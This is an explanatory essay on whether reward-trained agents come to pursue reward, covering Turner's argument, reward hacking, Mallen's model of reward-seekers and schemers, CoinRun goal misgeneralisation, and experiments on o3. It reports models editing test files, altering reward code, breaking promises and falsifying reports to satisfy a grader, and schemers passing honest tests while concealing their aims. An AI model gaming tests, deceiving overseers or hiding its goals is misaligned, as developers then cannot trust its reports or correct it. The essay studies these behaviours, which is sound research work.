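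An accurate reward can even train a worse policy than an inaccurate one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy may concentrate on a mediocre output and then improve very slowly. Suppose a policy produces an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and a useless one 49%, with accurate rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The policy's average reward is then 0.46. On average, an update changes each answer's weight by its probability times the gap between its reward and that average. The mediocre answer's weight rises by 0.22 and the excellent answer's by 0.0054. Soon nearly everything the policy produces earns about 0.9, so the gaps are small and further updates change little. If the reward for the mediocre answer is wrongly set at 0, its weight falls from the start and the excellent answer's rises.

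### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner, who had earlier proved the theorems about optimal policies and power, argued from the way these updates work that a very capable agent trained on reward should not be expected to pursue reward itself. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. This definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its popular descendant PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly and do not learn a model of the world to plan with.

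Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen the computations guiding the robot at those moments, which are about trash, such as recognising it and picking it up. If the robot later learns that pressing the button would strengthen its habit of pressing it, training has still given it no tendency to seek that effect. A robot that aims to clear up trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, because after enough presses it would stop clearing up trash. Gallow derived a similar bias towards keeping one's present desires.

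Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods eventually learn the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could manage, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If an agent has never seized the button that controls its reward, no update has strengthened its tendency to do so.

A more general objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, and so should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that aim at reward, at the goal or at red objects will all earn the same reward. Turner adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people do not organise their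 lives around that. This example is enough to refute the general rule that selecting for something produces agents that aim at it, but it is much weaker evidence about what gradient descent does to a neural network.

The most direct reply came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who argued in a comment on the essay that if an agent understands its situation well, it will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should eventually favour that policy. Steve Byrnes suggested that an agent might start aiming at the task early and then avoid experiences that would change its aim. Christiano thought the agent would keep aiming at the task in this way only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden noted that when humans provide the ratings, an agent can almost always get slightly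 more reward by working out what the rater will like.

This disagreement is largely about how often aiming at reward and aiming at the task earn different rewards during training. Treat the two aims as options A and B in the small policy. If they earn the same on every task, the average update favours neither. If aiming at the task misses a reward of 1 on one task in a hundred, the average update favours aiming at reward, but at first only a hundredth as strongly as in the original example. That could still be decisive over a long training run. However, the toy version applies only if the network already has both aims, which Turner doubted. If the robot works in a blue room, we would not expect it to start out thinking that tidying up will keep the walls blue, and Turner saw no better reason to expect early thoughts about reward.

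### When the policy can use reward

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objects that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of systems. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games, chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. A neural network estimates the value of the positions the search reaches, but if the search reaches the end of a game, the actual win or loss is used. The game's reward is therefore part of the calculation that picks the move, unlike with the policy choosing between A and B. Gwern argues that more searching corrects the network's errors, so the program's choices approach those that maximise reward. Programs that search in this way would give up territory when they were ahead to make victory safer, because the search counted only whether they won, not by how much.

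Turner agrees that a search directly on reward optimises reward, but denies that AlphaZero is a good example, since its network plays very well without the search. Turner's definition depends on whether an agent would take the reward and leave the task undone. It cannot settle this case, because the reward in these games only records a win.

Gwern's other objection applies even to the methods Turner had in mind. A policy trained by REINFORCE may itself learn a procedure that follows reward. A task might have two levers, one that gives a reward 80% of the time and another that gives one 20% of the time. A network with no inputs learns to pull the better lever. If the reward rates are swapped after training stops, it keeps pulling the same lever.

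A network with memory can be trained on many rounds in which the levers sometimes swap, with its past choices and payouts as input. After training, it can change levers following a run of failures even though its weights are fixed. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the levers swapped just before the run. Each failure is four times as likely if they swapped, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Four failures raise the odds from 1:999 to 256:999, and a fifth raises them to 1,024:999, just better than even. The best policy therefore changes levers after the fifth failure. REINFORCE can produce a network that follows this policy, even though the algorithm itself does not estimate whether the levers have swapped.

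The example shows that model-free training can produce a policy that follows reward. For this to happen, the network had to see its payouts, and the swaps had to make responding to them worthwhile. Gwern observes that a short rule for changing levers after enough failures could replace the trained network. Following reward therefore does not prove that a policy performs the inner search that Hubinger and colleagues used to define a mesa-optimiser.

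The network with memory resembles a language agent more closely. The agent usually cannot see its reward, but it can see test results and error messages, which often predicted the reward in training. A policy with fixed weights can therefore learn to keep trying different repairs until the tests pass.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

By 2025, language models often passed tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program that was supposed to calculate them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and people asked Turner whether it disproved the 2022 essay. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replies that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake,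 for example by rewriting the code that calculates the reward. Turner classes nearly all the observed cases as specification gaming and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also withdrew the original case's assumption that an agent learns what reward is only after training has shaped its other aims. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present from the start, and updates could then strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. A published experiment would refute this prediction if it showed a model that, without having been trained or told to maximise reward, chooses reward over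 completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

A reader replied to Turner's follow-up that the distinction hardly matters unless a model has a chance to overwrite its reward, and that a deployed model may have no reward to overwrite. Another reader described a model that was told to make a function run faster and changed the timer to show zero. This could be specification gaming or reward optimisation, depending on whether the timer counts as part of the reward function or as something the function measures.

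Whether an agent aims at reward or at the task itself matters for persistence. If two agents could collect the reward for a program without writing it, the one that aimed at reward would stop work and the one that aimed at the program would carry on. If the opportunity never comes up, their records could be identical. A model's written reasoning may not show which kind of agent it is either, because, as Turner notes, a sentence about getting higher reward may be a loose way of saying "doing well", a phrase copied from writing about AI, a step towards some other goal, or a statement of the model's actual goal.

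A model rewarded only for honest successes can still learn different lessons from them, because the label on an outcome does not determine which of the habits behind it training will strengthen. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained on outcomes that were all labelled correctly and still made reward hacking more common. They used a form of context distillation, in which a model produces answers under one prompt and is then trained on those answers under another.

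### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) puts these possibilities into one framework. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. The more the AI's actions would change without a pattern, the more influence that pattern has. Patterns gain influence to the extent that they cause behaviour that gets them selected, and reinforcement learning selects patterns that cause rewarded actions.

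Mallen calls a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that the AI believes will lead to some outcome. Mallen uses the word only to help predict behaviour, and does not claim that anything inside the AI is structured like a motive or a belief. A tendency to close every bracket in code counts as a motivation. So would each entry in the corridor table, if we described it as aiming at the move it prescribes.

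Mallen draws a causal diagram to predict which motivations will spread. In the diagram, an AI's actions affect its reward, its reward affects which patterns have influence once the system is deployed, and that influence has further effects in the world. A motivation does well if pursuing its aim also causes it to be selected. Mallen describes three kinds of motivation that can do this as well as possible.

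Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something that leads closely to it. They include reward-seekers and influence-seekers, the latter of which aim to keep their influence over the AI's behaviour even if that means earning somewhat less reward. Schemers aim at something that comes after selection. An AI whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips might seek reward in training so that its goal survives until it has the power to act on it. The last kind, which Mallen calls a kludge, is a mixture of narrow drives. One drive might be to pass whatever tests are present and another to please the person reading the answer, and together they could earn as much reward as a single overall aim.

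Suppose a coding task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and rejects correct code. The reward is the number of tests passed. Mallen also describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer the AI high reward for harmful or useless work to see whether it accepts. Idealised versions of each motivation would behave roughly as follows.

| What the AI aims at | Tests passed | Response to the honest test |
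|---|---|---|
| The code the developer wants | 9 | declines |
| Reward on the present task | 10 | accepts |
| Lasting influence on the AI's behaviour | 10 | declines, to avoid retraining |
| Paperclips in the long run | 10 | probably declines, to avoid retraining |
| Several narrow things, including passing any test | 10 | depends on the drives |

Only the motivation the developer intended loses reward in training. The other four earn the same reward, so developers cannot use it to tell them apart. The honest test separates the reward-seeker from the influence-seeker and the schemer, but those two respond as a well-behaved system would. If developers discard every model that fails this test, the one they keep might be good or might be concealing its aims.

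Developers can fix a faulty test or change the instructions to match what it rewards. In the second approach, called inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training to do what would otherwise be cheating, so that following instructions also earns full reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried this with two small language models on number puzzles. When the prompts included an instruction about a loophole, the models exploited it in nearly 100% of cases during training. Without the instruction, they almost stopped exploiting it. Reward had strengthened the cheating, but the learned habit depended on the prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

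### What decides among equally fit motivations

If several motivations earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one training produces. Mallen compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their odds unchanged. If training is three times as likely to arrive at a mixture of drives as at a reward-seeker, and both then receive the maximum reward, the odds remain three to one. Mallen calls the factors that set these starting odds implicit priors, but warns that the comparison is inexact because enough further training can gradually remove some of them.

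Training may favour a single aim because it is simpler than a mixture of drives. A reward-seeker or schemer can apply the same aim to every task, while a mixture needs a drive for each kind of task. A mixture also does badly on a new kind of task if the AI knows what would earn reward but has no drive to do it, and training will then strengthen any more general aim the AI has. This argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because a few drives may then be enough.

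A bias towards fast reasoning favours narrow drives, which can act without working out how an action serves a distant goal. It also favours reward-seekers over schemers, who have to reason that making paperclips, for example, requires power, and that gaining power requires reward. A reader of Mallen's post asked whether speed is a prior, since slow thinking should matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen replied that a language model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps for each token it produces, whatever the reward.

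Redwood Research adds an argument from disuse. A schemer must keep the rule that it should stop seeking reward when some other course would serve its long-term goal better. If that never happens in training, the rule goes unused and might fade, leaving an AI that seeks reward as a terminal goal rather than as a means. This is a plausible account of how a terminal goal could form, but the update rule alone does not establish it, because it does not imply that unused computations disappear.

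Counting goals favours scheming instead, because a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming and only a few aims count as fitness-seeking. Another reader objected that such counts are meaningless without an account of which goals a neural network is likely to learn. The objection is sound, and close to Thorstad's complaint about counting shuffled rewards. For example, if training has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching each of a thousand scheming goals, their combined chance is 0.1%, a tenth of the chance of one reward-seeking goal with a 1% chance.

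Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, probably matters most for present models. Many finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward. Their behaviour stays closer to the writing they learned from than to the policy that would earn the most reward. Mallen expects pretraining to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning, but does not expect even dangerously capable systems to have perfectly fit motivations.

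The model also leaves out causes that could matter more than any of these priors. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen says that an AI's own reflection might be the main source of its motivations, and that AIs that share memories could pass motivations to one another, much as human cultures do. The original model also does poorly if the order of events matters, for example when an early penalty stops an AI from ever trying a cheat that would have been rewarded later.

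The theory therefore predicts the behaviour of an agent that has learned to finish long tasks much better than it predicts the agent's motive. Training that rewards finished work will favour returning to the job after a setback, but an agent might return because of many separate habits, an aim to finish, an aim to be rewarded, or a plan that extends far beyond the task. *From personas to intentions* calls for evidence from model internals and interventions, as well as ordinary behaviour, to distinguish these explanations.

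## Experiments that change what is rewarded

When two aims earn the same reward in training, an experimenter can tell them apart by creating a situation where they lead to different actions. The best-known experiment of this kind used a video game with a single coin.

### A coin in a new place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, with a coin at the far right and obstacles in between. It dies if it hits an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

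Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ran past the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skill in the new levels but used it to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function had no loophole, since it rewarded only reaching the coin. But in training, running right had always led to the coin, so aiming for the coin and aiming for the right-hand end had produced the same reward, as in Turner's example of a goal that is also the only red object.

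The agents kept running to the right, even in levels they had never seen, although nobody had asked for this behaviour. Each agent was a feedforward network, which computes its next move from the current image and stores nothing for later. It therefore kept its direction by responding afresh to the screen at every step.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right, because the coin always stood next to a wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

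That result conflicts with the same agents' value estimates. PPO, the training method, trains a value estimate alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come, and uses it to adjust the policy. The estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the policy moved the agent away from the states that the value estimate ranked highest. Someone who took the value estimate as a record of what the agent wanted would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

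When only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the coin much more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in new levels. A little variation is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let its position vary within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

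Another of their games shows how an agent can keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. The agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. This behaviour is consistent with a terminal goal of having keys, but also with a learned reaction to the sight of a key.

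Langosco and colleagues do offer a formal test for whether a policy is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the policy takes. In one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and in the other it comes from a "device", a fixed policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the test is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

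They tried this in a small grid world. One policy always went to where the goal had been in training, and the test gave it a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. Another had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and the test gave it only 0.07. The test can thus distinguish a policy that keeps pursuing its old target from one that simply fails in a new situation. But it measures only behaviour, so the lookup table for the corridor would probably pass too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also does not specify how low the reward must be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring policies on how well they achieve the substitute goal, which never featured in their training. It finds that policies that fail at the intended goal can still pursue the substitute competently.

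CoinRun is good evidence about what causes persistent behaviour. A correct reward and a narrow set of levels were enough to make agents keep heading right, although no designer had specified that direction. It is not evidence that the agents searched for ways to reach the right-hand end, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### Rewarding the outcome or the next step

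A policy can move in the right direction but stop too early, or take an easy gain now and miss a better result later. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) kept the task the same and changed which steps earned reward, to see how far ahead the trained policy would look.

In each run, the environment hides one of four possible targets, and the agent has to identify it. The agent has six tools, each of which returns one of three readings, and its instructions list how likely each reading is for each target. Every call uses one or two units from a budget of two to eight, and during training the agent may make at most two, three or four calls. It can answer at any point, which ends the run. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, reduced by between 0.5% and 4% for each unit used. The agent sees the tool readings and its remaining budget but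 never sees a reward, so unlike the network with two levers, it cannot adjust to its rewards during a run.

A simplified version shows why looking ahead matters. The four targets are equally likely and form two groups of two, and the agent can make two calls without penalty. A group tool reveals which group the target is in. Each group also has a member tool that reveals which of its two members is the target, but returns a random reading if the target is in the other group. A shortcut tool names a single target and is right 60% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. After one call, the agent's best guess is right 50% of the time if it used the group tool and 60% of the time if it used the shortcut. An agent that follows a one-step rule, picking the call that most improves its next guess, therefore uses the shortcut. Even with the best possible second call, its final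 answer is right only about 73% of the time. An agent that plans ahead uses the group tool, then the member tool for that group, and is always right.

The better plan depends on having a second call. With only one call left, the planning agent would take the shortcut too.

Wu and colleagues calculated the exact optimal plan for every situation by working back from the end, as in the corridor, but with the agent's set of probabilities for the four targets in place of its position. They then trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Some networks earned reward only for the final outcome. Others earned a process reward after each step, equal to the increase in a verifier's confidence from the evidence, minus a penalty for the call. These networks got no credit at an earlier step for progress made later.

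The test used 1,024 situations in which the optimal plan and the one-step rule lead to different actions. Networks trained on outcomes matched the optimal plan in 88.7% of them and the one-step rule in 8.1%. For networks trained on the one-step process reward, the figures were 11.4% and 86.5%. All figures are averages over five training runs.

One might conclude that rewarding intermediate steps makes a policy short-sighted, but another version of the experiment rules this out. Wu and colleagues gave each situation a number, called its potential, and added to the outcome reward the change in potential at each step:

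reward for the step = outcome reward + (new potential − old potential)

The potential is zero at the end of the run. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the outcome reward minus the potential at the start, which no later action can affect. So although the networks received a reward at every step, ranking their actions by total reward gave the same order as ranking them by outcome. These networks agreed with the optimal plan in 87.9% of the test situations, almost as often as the networks rewarded only at the end.

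The short-sighted networks had information similar to that in the other networks but made different choices with it. Wu and colleagues trained a simple decoder to recover the correct probabilities of the four targets from each network's internal activity. The decoder's normalised error was 0.021 for networks trained on outcomes and 0.024 for those trained on the next step.

### What changes when the budget changes

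If a policy takes later steps into account, its choice should depend on how many steps remain. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving a network the same evidence and available actions twice, changing only the number of calls it had left. They measured the share of probability that moved between actions.

When the remaining calls went from two to four, the reference version of the optimal plan shifted 20.4% of its probability. The networks trained on outcomes shifted 18.7%, and those trained on the next step shifted 2.1%. Raising the remaining budget from two units to four gave similar shifts of 17.3%, 16.1% and 1.8%, respectively. The constraint therefore affected the choices of the outcome-trained networks much more, although both kinds had trained under the same limits. A budget can encourage planning only if the training reward depends on how the budget is later used.

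Wu and colleagues also varied the credit discount γ, which sets how much credit an earlier action gets for later progress. Their process reward was based on how much each step raised the probability of the best answer. At γ = 0, an action gets credit only for its immediate gain, so the reward favours the one-step rule. At γ = 1, the gains add up to the final probability minus the starting one, and the reward favours the optimal plan.

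The simplified example shows what happens in between. The group tool raises the probability of a correct guess by 0.25, and the next call raises it by another 0.5. The shortcut raises it by 0.35, and the best second call adds about 0.13. The group tool therefore earns more when

0.25 + 0.5γ > 0.35 + 0.13γ

which holds when γ is above about 0.27. Other situations have other thresholds, so raising γ corrects the training reward in some situations before others. Wu and colleagues counted the ordering violations, meaning situations in which an action that is not best for the outcome is best, or tied for best, under the training reward.

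| Credit discount γ | Ordering violations in 1,024 situations | Agreement with optimal plan | Agreement with one-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.50 | 836 | 21.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.70 | 482 | 49.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.85 | 164 | 76.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.90 | 58 | 84.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 87.9% | 8.8% |

The learned behaviour switches from mostly one-step to mostly long-horizon between credit discounts of 0.50 and 0.70. The violations disappear between 0.90 and 0.95, and the behaviour hardly changes after that. At 0.70 and 0.85, the rule that best matched the networks looked two calls ahead, so their effective horizon seems to have lengthened gradually. Wu and colleagues point out that the credit discount is not itself a number of steps to look ahead. The exact thresholds are specific to this set of situations. In a broader set of 4,096, which included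 closer choices, 24 violations remained at 0.95 and none at 0.99.

The contrast between outcome and process rewards also appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues described the targets and tools to it in ordinary sentences with made-up names, and it chose each action by replying with a single letter. They measured how much of the model's probability would have to move for it to match the optimal plan or the one-step rule. After training on outcomes, the model was closer to the optimal plan (0.131) than to the one-step rule (0.191). After training on the next step, it was closer to the one-step rule (0.114) than to the plan (0.268). The order stayed the same when they reworded the descriptions. When they swapped the descriptions between tools, the model no longer resembled either rule, which suggests that it had been using the descriptions' content.

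The language model is weaker evidence for long-range planning than the small networks are. A rule that looks only two calls ahead was 0.155 away from the outcome-trained model, nearly as close as the optimal plan. The runs were also far shorter than those of an agent that works for 25 hours. When Wu and colleagues allowed the small outcome-trained networks six calls, the networks used more than four in 5.0% of runs, compared with 8.0% for the optimal policy. The task doesn't test whether an agent returns to its course after being pushed off it.

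Wu and colleagues also caution that matching a candidate rule does not identify the algorithm inside the network. The outcome-trained networks might search through sequences of calls or rely on learned shortcuts. The experiment does establish that changing the reward alone can change how much a policy will give up now for a better result later, a trade-off that long tasks constantly require. It did this without changing the network's design or rewarding curiosity.

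### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The networks in the tool experiment had no information about their reward or the existence of a grader. A language model has information about both, so it could learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. The behavioural selection model implies that it would then score the same as a model that aims for what the developer wants, as long as the grader rewards the same thing.

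*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what the model believes. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. For example, a reward-seeking model will try hard to pass certain tests if it thinks its reward depends on them, and will put its effort elsewhere if it comes to think they no longer count. Such a model could be very persistent, but what it persisted at would depend on its beliefs about the grader.

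Højmark and colleagues change the model's belief about the grader's preferences with synthetic document finetuning. They write a description of a world in which some claim is true, and a language model expands it into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as it learned from ordinary text in pretraining. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might copy it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simplest, but a capable model may not believe the statement, or may take it for a test and choose whatever it thinks the evaluators want to see.

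The effects of changing a single belief turned out to be hard to interpret. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional European law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must want that style too and adopted it. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes might infer that users like it as well, and change its behaviour for their sake.

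The contrastive version of the method prevents this by setting the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double ones. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate of single quotation marks, the effect of the grader is

R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − R(grader prefers double, leadership single)

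A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference over the other one. A model that ignored both preferences would use single quotation marks equally often in the two cases, so the difference would be zero.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the copies trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original model's leaning towards graders and to weak training of that copy. Their explanation is plausible, but the check was still not a complete success.

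They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the balance between the two sides changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on a set of agentic coding exercises, which are closer to the long tasks at issue here.

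### The broken promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. In this scenario, the model has to complete a programming task with a file-editing tool that needs administrator rights. A supervisor will grant those rights only if the model promises not to use the tool, so the model can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
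|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. In a second scenario, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

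The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at about the same rate before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards completion left its behaviour nearly unchanged, while learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the deception. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because all of the documents contain so much discussion of honesty.

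Under Turner's definition, a reward optimiser would take a reward and leave the work undone. The promise test also does not show this, because the grader in the documents favoured finished work. One transcript comes closer. A user asked the late checkpoint for an odd number, but an attached note showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly set the user's request aside. Because the researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, it shows that this behaviour can happen but not how often.

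The gap might also have grown because the late checkpoint, which mentions the documents more often in its reasoning, is better at applying their contents to a task. Højmark and colleagues checked this for the coding-style tests by counting only the responses in which the model correctly recalled someone's preference. The gap still grew, but this left very few responses from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of ten of the 14 sets of tasks. Direct questions gave better evidence, because all four checkpoints recalled almost perfectly what the documents had said about the grader. Further training on documents may also change a model in unintended ways, and the results come from a single training run. I think the evidence that o3 became more responsive to its grader is fairly strong for short coding tasks and much weaker for long ones.

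Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded passing tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. The researchers measured how much each model's use of a compact way of writing lists in Python shifted towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the change, because the documents never mentioned it. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general, though to very different degrees.

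### Approval as an end or as a means

These experiments cannot establish whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake. A model with approval as its terminal goal would behave the same way in them as a schemer that wants approval only to avoid retraining. Both would break the promise if they believed the grader rewards completion and keep it if they believed the grader rewards honesty.

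The method changes what the grader is supposed to reward but not the grader's power over the model, so it does not separate a model with approval as its terminal goal from one that seeks approval only as protection. The two differ only in how they would respond if that power disappeared. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to convince a model that a grader was still giving scores but that the scores could no longer affect its training, its deployment or anything else. The first model would still try to score well, while the second would have no reason to. Redwood Research describes further aims that could produce the same results, such as having each action reinforced or being deployed. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both terminal and instrumental forms, so a high score on their measure is not evidence of a terminal goal.

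Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that the training signal shapes both the direction of persistent behaviour and its effective horizon. In CoinRun, the effect came from which situations were rewarded, and in the tool task, from how much credit was given for later results. The o3 results also show that continued training can produce a policy that tracks the grader. Such a policy may work steadily towards an outcome and then abandon it when its beliefs about the grader change, so persistence on one task is weak evidence that the model values that task's outcome.

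## Experiments that add or remove intrinsic reward

The agents in CoinRun and the tool task earned reward often enough to learn from it, but in many long tasks reward is too rare for that. If a task gives reward only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, a policy that moves at random will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Every other attempt earns zero, and in the basic form of REINFORCE a reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

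Researchers introduced intrinsic rewards largely to get learners past this point. Because they can add or remove such a reward without changing the rest of the agent, their experiments also test what intrinsic motivation, in the computer scientist's sense, contributes to persistent behaviour.

### Rewarding novelty and control

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the total reward at step t as

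rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the task reward and iₜ is the bonus. A simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its present state. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so the agent gains more by moving on. Counting doesn't work in a video game, where almost no screen appears twice in exactly the same form, and researchers have to estimate novelty in some other way.

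One estimate is prediction error. A second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the bonus is the size of its error. The bonus shrinks as the network learns about a place. But if the agent finds a coin to toss, the network can never learn to predict the result, so the bonus never disappears. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a screen of static would attract the agent in the same way.

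Random network distillation gives the second network a prediction problem that always has a definite answer. The programmers first create a target network with random weights, which they never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for the same screen. A predictor network receives the same screen and outputs its own list, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two lists. Gradient descent then adjusts the predictor to reduce that difference, so the bonus is small for screens like those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones. With the coin, the predictor only has to match the target's output for heads and its output for tails. After enough tosses it can do both, so the bonus fades even though nobody can predict the next toss.

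Empowerment rewards control instead of novelty. Belikov defines the empowerment of a state s as the most information that the agent's action A can carry about the next state S′. For a given way of choosing actions, that information is

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when many different things could happen next, and the second is low when the action settles which of them does. In the middle of a grid, an agent that picks one of four directions at random could end up in any of four cells, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the direction removes all of it, so the empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end, where three of the four moves do nothing, the agent can only leave or stay, and the empowerment is 1 bit. On ice that sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it does, the empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0.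 A prediction-error bonus would be high on the ice for as long as the agent stayed there.

### Montezuma's Revenge

This game became the standard test of exploration because, as *Go-Explore* (2019) explains, a player must get hundreds of actions exactly right to get from one reward to the next. A classical planning method that searches through possible moves scores nothing because there are far too many of them. Burda and colleagues report that an agent moving at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. DQN, the early deep Q-learning algorithm that got stuck in that room, learns to predict from the screen how much reward each action will lead to. When researchers added a count-based bonus to it in 2016, it explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

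| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| PPO with the game's reward only | 2,497 |
| Deep Q-learning with a count-based bonus | 3,700 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore without knowledge of the game | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with some knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

The agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus did worse than the agent with no bonus. In these tests, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through. The agent with the bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions would always fail.

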